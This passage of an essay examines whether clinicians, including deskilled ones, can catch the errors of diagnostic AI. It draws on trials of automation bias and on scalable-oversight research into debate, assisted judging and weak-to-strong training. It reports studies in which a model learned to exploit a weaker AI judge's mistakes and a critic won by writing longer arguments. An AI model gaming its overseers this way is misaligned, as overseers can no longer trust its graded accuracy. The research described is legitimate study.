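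The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. In one of the experiments, which involved identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers tested bird classification, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

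Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. In the formula, skill raises *d*/*f*. This supports preserving expertise, though the benefit appeared where the experts still outperformed the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, so a better display may not make up for lost skill.

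The best-known trial with doctors fits this pattern. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial doesn't provide *d* or *f*, because it graded the physicians' reasoning and didn't count how often they changed the model's right and wrong answers. Access to a chatbot also differs from reviewing its diagnosis, since a doctor may ignore the chatbot or ask it the wrong thing.

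Later trials have had better results for doctors working with AI, but they still haven't clearly shown that the two together beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a second trial, on decisions about patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it, but took longer and didn't automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, doctors diagnosed better with the AI whether it gave its opinion first or second, but the trial didn't show that doctor and AI together were better than the AI alone.

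The Harvard-led comparison described earlier, in which o1-preview matched or surpassed physicians, tested the two separately, so it doesn't settle whether those physicians would have improved the model's answers. A weaker diagnostician may still catch mistakes that a stronger one makes. These results also may not hold in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the AI makes its suggestion.

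### Why wrong answers get through

Automation bias lowers *d*. Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

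These figures give rough values for the formula. The inexperienced radiologists had a *d* of 20% and an *f* of 20%, so they were no more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a right one. The very experienced had a *d* of 46% and an *f* of 18%. With suggestions wrong in 30% of cases, the condition requires a ratio of *d* to *f* above 2.3. The very experienced narrowly met it and would have had an error rate of about 29%, compared with 38% for the inexperienced. Experience helped mainly by raising *d*. Unlike the deskilled doctor in the example, the inexperienced radiologists did not accept right suggestions more often than the experienced ones did.

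A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would not stay in use for long, and doctors who rarely see an error may be less alert to one. Some of what looks like automation bias may also be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. A wrong second opinion from a human might therefore mislead doctors too.

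Researchers disagree about whether expertise protects doctors from being misled by AI. In a review of automation complacency, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that experts are no less susceptible than amateurs, because complacency is partly a habit that people learn from using a machine that usually works. They cite a 2023 crossover study in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to misleading AI advice. That advice was associated with nearly half of the errors the clinicians made with AI, yet all of them denied that it had misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with an AI's mistakes more often. Both can be right if experts become complacent about as easily as anyone else but notice more errors when they do check the AI's output.

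Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra work. They weren't clinicians, but doctors with a long queue of patients have the same reason to accept a suggestion. If a hospital makes doctors write a paragraph to justify each override but lets them accept the AI's answer with one click, they will probably override it less often, both when it is wrong and when it is right.

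Doctors don't always defer to AI. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use software that predicts a patient's risk and displays the data behind the prediction. Senior clinicians examined the data to challenge the prediction, while juniors used it to organise their own analysis. This more thorough checking didn't visibly improve accuracy, which stayed about the same as without the software, but the clinicians became more confident.

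*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot, but because the notes were so similar, the trial also provides little evidence about whether they could correct it.

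### Why right answers get rejected

The more accurate the AI, the more it matters how often doctors reject its correct answers (*f*). They do so surprisingly often, yet discussions of human oversight usually concentrate on the AI errors that doctors fail to catch.

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* describes the main design, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases: 15 with only the image, 15 with the image and the AI's prediction, 15 with the image and the patient's history, and 15 with all three. They reported how probable they thought each abnormality was, which showed how far the AI moved their opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, call the result "automation neglect" because the radiologists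 gave the AI's prediction too little weight.

Campagner and colleagues provide data for estimating both rates from seven clinical studies. Doctors in these studies gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The counts yield *e*, *d* and *f* for each study. The AI was real in the studies of spinal fractures and colorectal lesions and simulated in the other five. The table also includes a lung pathology trial by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*.

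| Task | Doctors' error alone | AI's error alone | Error together | *d* | *f* | *d*/*f* (needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 23.7% | 19.8% | 22.7% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 (4.1) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 40.7% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 (2.3) |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 27.0% | 16.5% | 22.1% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 (5.0) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 22.3% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 (4.2) |
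| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 21.2% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 (3.5) |
| Colitis activity | 17.4% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.1 (4.0) |
| Colorectal lesions | 23.1% | 27.1% | 19.8% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 (2.7) |
| Lung pathology | 16.8% | 2.3% | about 8.5% | 22% | about 7% | 3 (43) |

Doctors improved on the AI in three of the eight studies, the same three in which they were already better than the AI. In the other five, the AI would have done better alone. This agrees with the meta-analysis, but eight studies that weren't randomly selected can't establish a general rule.

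Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their counts suggest that, at least for the knee scans, too much trust in their own judgment hurt the radiologists more than too much trust in the AI. The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a slightly higher share than doctors did in the colitis study, where the combination succeeded. But they also rejected 249 of its correct answers, and in 238 of those cases they kept their own mistaken first diagnosis. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first, which many people recommend to protect their skill, may make this more likely.

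The lung study has the most accurate AI in the table. Eight pathologists, half of them senior, read 658 cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, which Guo and colleagues reasonably present as a success. But the answer the AI displayed was right 97.7% of the time, and wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists corrected 26 of those 120 errors and, judging by the published totals, made a wrong diagnosis roughly 350 times when the AI was right. With the same *d* and *f*, they would have been more accurate than the AI only if it erred in more than about 24% of cases. The study took place at a single institution, and the AI might do worse elsewhere.

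The same study offers a reason why *d* was so low. The pathologists found the same cases difficult as the AI did. In 93 of the 120 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The pathologists therefore can't have been right unaided in more than a third of the 120, compared with 83% of readings overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recommends counting automation bias only when wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, which happened in just 12 of the 93.

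The made-up example in the section on keeping expertise assumed that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In this case the pathologists' mistakes were related to their AI's, so their skill was a weaker safeguard than their accuracy alone suggests.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used hospital records to follow 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI reported no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Individual radiologists varied widely, and some still rejected half of the AI's flags after years of use.

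The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would have lowered *f*, and they may also have stopped checking, which would have lowered *d*. It's impossible to tell from the records because they contain no reference standard, an independent finding of who was right. In published tests, such programs average 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If one scan in seven shows a clot, nearly half of such a program's flags would be false, and a radiologist who rejects only 12% of its flags would be accepting many clots that aren't there. This hospital system's program may be much better than average. Mortality stayed about the same after the program was introduced, which is mildly reassuring, but most diagnostic errors wouldn't show up in mortality figures.

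### When the AI hears the doctor's opinion first

The formula assumes that the AI makes its diagnosis independently and the doctor then reviews it. But a doctor who consults a language model often tells it what she suspects, and then *e* depends partly on her.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects AI diagnoses in 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone, then received the same description with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The attached reasoning was either expert and included the right diagnosis, or represented an inexperienced clinician who had not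 thought of it.

When given the expert's reasoning, the models included the right diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, because the answer was on the expert's list. When given the misleading reasoning, they included it less often, by 5.4 points on average, though the models differed a great deal. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the comparison, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced its loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4.

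The models also repeated harmful suggestions from the misleading reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the suggestions that clinicians had graded as most harmful, meaning they could lead to death. When the researchers ran each model 20 times and kept only what it recommended in more than half of the runs, the average share of these suggestions that the models repeated fell from 32% to 5%. The researchers also told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, which restored much of their lost accuracy.

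This experiment points to a second way a doctor's skill can help patients. A skilled doctor may catch the AI's errors, and she may also prevent some by giving it better information and ideas. A doctor who has lost the skill may introduce an error and then fail to catch it, because the AI appears to have reached her conclusion independently. In those cases, *e* rises and *d* falls at the same time.

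The experiment simulated the clinicians' side of the conversation, so it doesn't show how often real doctors mislead an AI in this way. The weakness seems to be shrinking in newer models. A hospital can easily avoid much of it by having the AI give its diagnosis before the doctor shares hers, although that order exposes her to the AI's mistakes.

### Reviewers who have actually lost skill

None of these experiments tested reviewers whose skill had declined through working with AI. The studies that Campagner and colleagues collected involved practising clinicians who presumably still had the skill, so the estimates of *d* apply to people like them. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies tested for a decline, but they measured how well doctors performed without AI, not how well they corrected it.

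Less experienced clinicians are the nearest substitute for deskilled ones. In the mammography experiment, their *d* was less than half that of the very experienced. In the selective-prediction study, the AI's wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy from 64% to 58%, and that of nurse practitioners and similar staff from 68% to 45%, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. The junior lung pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points from the AI and the seniors 4.4, as one would expect if the juniors had more errors for it to correct.

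But unlike a novice, a deskilled expert may remember which mistakes the software tends to make even if she can no longer read the scan well herself, and then her *d* would fall less than her unaided performance. She may also have an expert's confidence and seniority, which could keep her *f* high when a novice would give way. It is therefore still a guess whether deskilled experts would resemble the deferential doctor or the overconfident one in the worked example, and the answer determines whether deskilling makes a doctor who reviews an accurate AI less harmful or more harmful.

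Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate how the AI affected their radiologists' diagnostic skill, using the fact that sites adopted it at different times. To learn how a change in skill affects oversight, researchers would also have to show the same AI diagnoses, including known errors, to clinicians who have relied on AI for years and to similar clinicians who haven't. They would need to count both the errors each group catches and the correct diagnoses it rejects.

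## Whether people can oversee systems that exceed them

People in other fields also have to check machines that do better than they do. Officials review software that predicts crime or child neglect, and AI developers expect to build systems whose work none of their staff can fully follow. Developers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. If these methods succeed, a doctor might supervise a diagnostic AI with far less skill than she would need to make the diagnoses herself, but if they fail, she may supervise it poorly even if she has kept all her skill.

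### Oversight as a formality

When a reviewer disagrees with a system that outperforms her, either she has missed something or the system has made a mistake. In both cases, the system's answer seems wrong to her. Sceptics conclude that she can't tell which has happened, so her approval is a formality.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green argues that research gives little support to any of these approaches. People often reject good predictions and follow bad ones, and training reduces the problem without removing it. Evaluating a prediction is, in Green's words, "more difficult than simply making a prediction on one's own". A reviewer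 has to make her own prediction and then decide which of the two to trust.

Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the program. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, judges must be able to tell good scores from bad. A hospital that tells its doctors to use an AI but never to rely on it puts them in the same position as those judges.

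Green also thinks oversight rules shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a hospital could make a radiologist approve AI reports faster than anyone can read the films, then hold her responsible for a missed tumour.

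The Detroit case is good evidence about blame but poor evidence that people can't judge a superior system, because this system was terrible and the match was plainly wrong. Much of Green's other evidence concerns predictions of what someone will do, which nobody can check when the prediction is made. Green also mentions an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their software's errors.

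Green would keep people in some decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its staff can oversee it and get approval from the public or an elected body. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would mostly leave it to the algorithm. In medicine, this is close to Ethan Goh's test, described earlier, of whether a doctor improves on the AI alone.

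### Checking an answer and finding one

The main reply to the sceptics is that people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, relied on this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) to explain his optimism about supervising advanced AI. He calls it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Similarly, a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes little time.

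Green and Leike seem to contradict each other because they have different tasks in mind. A person can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits, without solving it. A reviewer has no such shortcut for checking a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, so she has to make her own prediction. Whether checking an answer is easier than finding one therefore depends on whether there is a test that is simpler than doing the task.

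Some diagnoses are easier to check than to make. If an AI draws a box around a possible polyp, the endoscopist only has to judge that spot, which is easier than searching the whole bowel. If an AI reports a suspicious lump in a lung, a doctor can order a biopsy, and a pathologist can usually settle whether it is cancer. The doctor doesn't need to know how to find such lumps herself, but the pathologist must still be able to recognise cancer cells.

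There is no comparable way to confirm a confident "normal". A radiologist can check a reported lump by looking at one place in the image, but checking a "normal" means searching the whole film, which takes the same skill and about as much time as if the AI had never read it. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the program missed 20 tumours among nearly 10,000 films that it called normal. Sending all those patients for CT scans would leave little point in taking the X-rays, and waiting to see who falls ill would be too late for the patients who do.

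Many answers fall between these extremes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person questioning a single AI about its answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

Suppose a chatbot blames a patient's rash on a new drug. The doctor checks whether the rash began after the first dose and whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug. Suppose also that when she does the checks properly, a correct diagnosis always passes both, while a wrong one passes each 30% of the time by coincidence, and the checks are independent. She then accepts 9% of wrong diagnoses. If she instead gets the result of each check backwards one time in ten, she accepts about 12% of wrong diagnoses and rejects 19% of correct ones.

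Deskilling affects only the second rate. A doctor who has forgotten how to recognise drug rashes could still ask about dates reliably, so that smaller skill might be enough for this diagnosis. But the only thorough way to check a "normal" scan is to read it, and a deskilled doctor will do that badly.

### Two AIs and a judge

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which answer is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one AI argues that a patient's chest pain comes from his heart and cites an abnormal heart tracing. The other replies that the tracing is two years old. The doctor can check the date even if she can't interpret the tracing.

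Debate could also make some false "normal" reports easier to check. A second AI with the job of disputing the report might point to a shadow behind the heart, giving the doctor one place to examine. But this fails if both AIs miss the tumour, and a critic whose job is to object will raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 "normal" films include two with tumours, and the critic finds one of these but also objects to 3% of the healthy films. The doctor then has to judge about 31 objections, only one of which is right. She no longer has to search every film, but she still has to tell a tumour from a harmless shadow.

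Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which debate raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60% to 88%. The debaters in that experiment had information the judges lacked, and in later work without this advantage, the benefit shrank or disappeared. Debate may therefore help mainly by bringing evidence to the judge's attention. That would be useful to a doctor who has no time to read a 400-page medical record, but less useful to a radiologist who can already see the whole image.

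*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. Its experiments involved 507 judgements by people without expertise in the scientific and technological topics debated. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

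The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing coins after the debate would also have raised the participants' accuracy to about 50%, and there were apparently only 92 participants, judging by the percentages. In a larger pool that included people who read debates before a group discussion, accuracy was 61.3%, which is harder to attribute to luck. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so they had some idea of when to trust themselves. Debate let people without expertise do somewhat better than guessing, but that is far from accurate enough for diagnosing cancer.

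A more capable judge would probably do better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used AI models as both judges and debaters to study how success at oversight changes with the gap in ability between them. They measured ability in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges were better at finding the truth, while more capable debaters were hardly better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge might not do much worse as the debaters improve.

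Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a trusted AI oversaw a stronger one, which could then oversee an even stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often with stronger systems. This estimate extrapolates from AI judges and assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, so it can't be applied directly to doctors. It is also based on general ability, and nobody has tested whether an intelligent doctor who can no longer read scans would judge a debate about a scan as well as one who still can.

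Oversight also depends on how a judge uses objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of AI models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objection instead of checking it. These differences plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. One critique worked about as well as a longer debate, which would matter to a busy doctor, though she would still need enough skill to check the critique.

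### Helping the judge

Another method is to give the judge an AI assistant that finds evidence, points out flaws or does part of the checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this by asking people to decide whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. A fact-checking AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest.

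The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Showing search results with selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. With this help, people were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did about as well as they had without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Neither search results alone nor two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, made a clear difference in either case. Perhaps debate adds little when people can look things up, as these participants could.

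People and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy when the people were shown quotations. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps partly through practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. This suggests that the right kind of assistance depends on the judge's skill, so software designed for doctors in full practice might not suit the same doctors after ten years of relying on it.

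When the evidence is easy to read, this method takes less skill than diagnosis. A doctor who can't remember which drugs damage the liver can still tell whether a quotation from a drug manual answers her question. Images are harder to judge. The software could show last year's scan beside today's and let her compare them, but she can recognise a change that matters only if she knows how to read scans. If the software marks the change for her, she is already relying on part of its verdict.

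*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a more demanding arrangement, in which an AI interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A doctor then reviews the case, edits the proposed diagnosis and plan if necessary, and authorises what the patient is told. If the findings seem poorly supported, she can contact the patient herself. She has to notice what the AI failed to ask, which probably takes most of the skill needed to take a history.

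### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong training*, a person or a weaker AI teaches a stronger AI, in the hope that the student will outperform the teacher. The teacher labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the student learns from the labels. If the mistakes are scattered, the student may learn what the correct labels have in common and ignore the mistakes. But if a doctor always labels flat polyps as normal, her mistakes form a pattern, and the student can learn to make the same mistakes.

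Researchers measure success by the share of a performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose a doctor labels scans correctly 80% of the time, and an AI trained on perfect labels would reach 96%. If the same AI reaches 92% when it learns from her labels, it has recovered 12 of the 16 points, or three quarters. Margondai and colleagues report that in 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, weak supervision recovered much, but not all, of the stronger model's capability.

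Weak-to-strong training requires diagnostic skill from whoever labels the examples, though not from the doctor who later uses the AI. Doctors who have absorbed an earlier AI's errors would be especially bad labelers, because their mistakes would follow a pattern. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by using biopsy results as labels. Where no independent result exists, the method would be more useful, but it would also be harder to tell whether it had worked.

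An AI model can also learn to satisfy a weaker judge without becoming more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker AI judge accepted. The rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for longer. The model's best accuracy was then 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it learned from the correct answers.

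The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's criticisms, because the judge favoured long arguments and the critic had been winning almost every time by writing more. The test used mathematics problems and an AI judge, but a hurried doctor could have similar weaknesses.

Clinical AI can run into the same difficulty, because developers also use AI judges to grade its answers. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that developers who use these grades to choose between versions of a system can end up favouring errors that the judge overlooks, and want an independent clinical test of every change made this way. AI judges also reduce the number of experts needed but still depend on some. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) built and tested a judge called PrecepTron using 9,217 scores that 11 physicians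 had given to answers from clinicians and AI models.

### Where medicine is easier, and where it is harder

Much of the research on scalable oversight prepares for systems whose work nobody can verify, such as an AI that designs a research programme. In medicine, doctors can eventually check many diagnoses against a biopsy result, what a surgeon finds, or whether the patient recovers. Many diagnostic tasks are also narrow and repetitive, so a hospital can compare thousands of an AI's answers to the same question with what later happened and learn how often it is wrong, even if no doctor could have recognised the errors at the time. A program that only draws boxes around polyps also can't argue a doctor out of her opinion the way a chatbot can.

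But doctors usually have to act before they know the outcome. They also can't treat the same patient in two ways to see which diagnosis was right. Experts also sometimes disagree about what counts as a correct answer. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two board-certified clinicians graded the same 100 AI answers to questions about patients' records. One accepted 26 and the other 13, mainly because they disagreed about incomplete answers. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so the two would probably agree more often in ordinary work. Still, a debate can't lead a judge to the right answer if competent judges disagree about what counts as right.

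Time is another constraint. The debates that Carro and colleagues used could run to 600 words, which probably takes longer to read than many radiologists spend on a chest X-ray. A hospital could reserve debates and assistance for cases in which the AI has low confidence, much as Jain and colleagues did with low-confidence sentences. But their figures imply that slightly more than half of the AI's errors were in high-confidence sentences, which nobody reviewed. Likewise, nobody at the hospital would review a case that the AI had confidently but wrongly labelled normal.

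## Rare cases, outages and the cost of staying in practice

People who trust diagnostic AI with ordinary patients often still want doctors who can diagnose without it. They argue that doctors need to recognise diseases they may see only once in a career and to keep working when the software goes down. On this view, a doctor's unaided skill is insurance, and whether it is worth having depends on how often patients need it and what it takes to maintain.

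### Rare diseases

Rare diseases give an AI few examples to learn from, but they can give an individual doctor even fewer, because she sees only her own patients. An endocrinologist might see a particular disorder once in thirty years, while a language model can learn from every published report of it.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 doctors with PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. The test used 82 difficult endocrinology cases, sorted by how common the disease is. The doctors and PULSE each gave a first choice and three alternatives.

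| | First choice right | Right diagnosis among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist (1) | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| PULSE | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Junior specialists (8) | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents (8) | 23.4% | 30.7% |

The junior specialists did worse on rarer diseases. For diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, their first choice was right 25.6% of the time. Five of them then read PULSE's answers, and afterwards got between 46.7% and 50% of these cases right.

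Huang and colleagues' data don't fully support their description of PULSE's accuracy as stable across the groups. With each step to a rarer group, the odds of a right diagnosis fell by 31% for the junior specialists and by 22% for PULSE. The fall for PULSE could be chance, but a real decline would have been harder to detect in PULSE than in the junior specialists, because PULSE answered each case only once, whereas the researchers pooled the answers of several junior specialists. It is safer to conclude that PULSE did much better than inexperienced doctors and about as well as one senior specialist, though another senior specialist might have scored quite differently.

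In the rarest group, the junior specialists' odds of a right diagnosis were less than a third of the senior specialist's. If only doctors at the senior specialist's level can match the AI on rare diseases, a hospital gains little protection by keeping everyone moderately well practised, and would need to keep a few very good doctors instead.

Microsoft's comparison of AI and physicians, mentioned earlier, used cases that are hard but not always rare. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents 304 case puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a sort of interview. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate AI with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The diagnoses range from COVID-19 pneumonia to a tumour that caused low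 blood sugar in a newborn.

OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly by itself. It reached 85.5% when Microsoft's software had it simulate several panels of doctors who proposed diagnoses, challenged them and monitored the cost of tests. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases. They averaged about 20%, and the best scored 41%. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel software, it asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, and he admitted he had.

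As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, a general practitioner would normally send such patients to a specialist, so it might be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team. Their result fits other evidence, though. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's older o1 model listed the right diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 cases from the journal Nori and colleagues used, and listed it first for 52%.

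The pilot study of OpenEvidence mentioned earlier (Paragi 2026, *OpenEvidence*) seems to suggest the opposite. The questions came from specialist board examinations and had ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%. OpenEvidence scored 34%, and its slower research mode scored 41%. Neither gave "I don't know" as an answer, and about 2% of OpenEvidence's answers weren't among the ten options.

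This is a good reason not to rely on OpenEvidence for such questions, but it doesn't show that people are better at rare diseases. An examination question can be hard without concerning a rare disease, and a score of 34% doesn't show how a doctor would have done. TechTarget also reports that OpenEvidence has since built a model called Darwin, which beat three leading general models on the same set of questions in the company's own tests. Company tests warrant some caution. OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on questions from the American licensing examination, but in a later comparison that TechTarget describes, it correctly answered 89.6% of 500 questions in that style, while Google's Gemini answered 97.4%. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven studies, found that the tool did best where guidelines cover the question and was less consistent in complex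 cases.

So on written cases, rarity is if anything a reason to consult an AI. But every patient in the Microsoft test had a disease worth publishing, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often their system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Such errors matter a great deal when a disease is rare. If a million patients with vague symptoms consulted an AI, about ten of them would have a disease that affects one person in 100,000. An AI that recognised eight of the ten, but also wrongly suggested the disease to one patient in a thousand, would raise about 1,000 false suspicions, or 125 for every real case it found.

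Huang and colleagues found that PULSE favoured complicated explanations without enough evidence and tended to suggest cancer when findings were alarming. A patient who lies still for weeks can develop high blood calcium because unused bone breaks down, and PULSE could mistake this for a sign of a tumour. A doctor who has seen many immobile patients would probably think of the harmless explanation first. But PULSE recognised Liddle syndrome, a rare inherited cause of high blood pressure that the residents had not listed. Doctors may therefore help most in diagnosing rare diseases by knowing the common ones well, a skill they maintain on routine cases.

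The tests of PULSE and the Microsoft system also used written descriptions, so their results may not carry over to programs that read images. A language model can learn about a disease from a handful of case reports, but an image program generally needs many labelled pictures. A colonoscopy program has therefore hardly learned to find rare kinds of growth, which strengthens the case for human skill at spotting unusual things in images.

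### Conditions the AI was not built for

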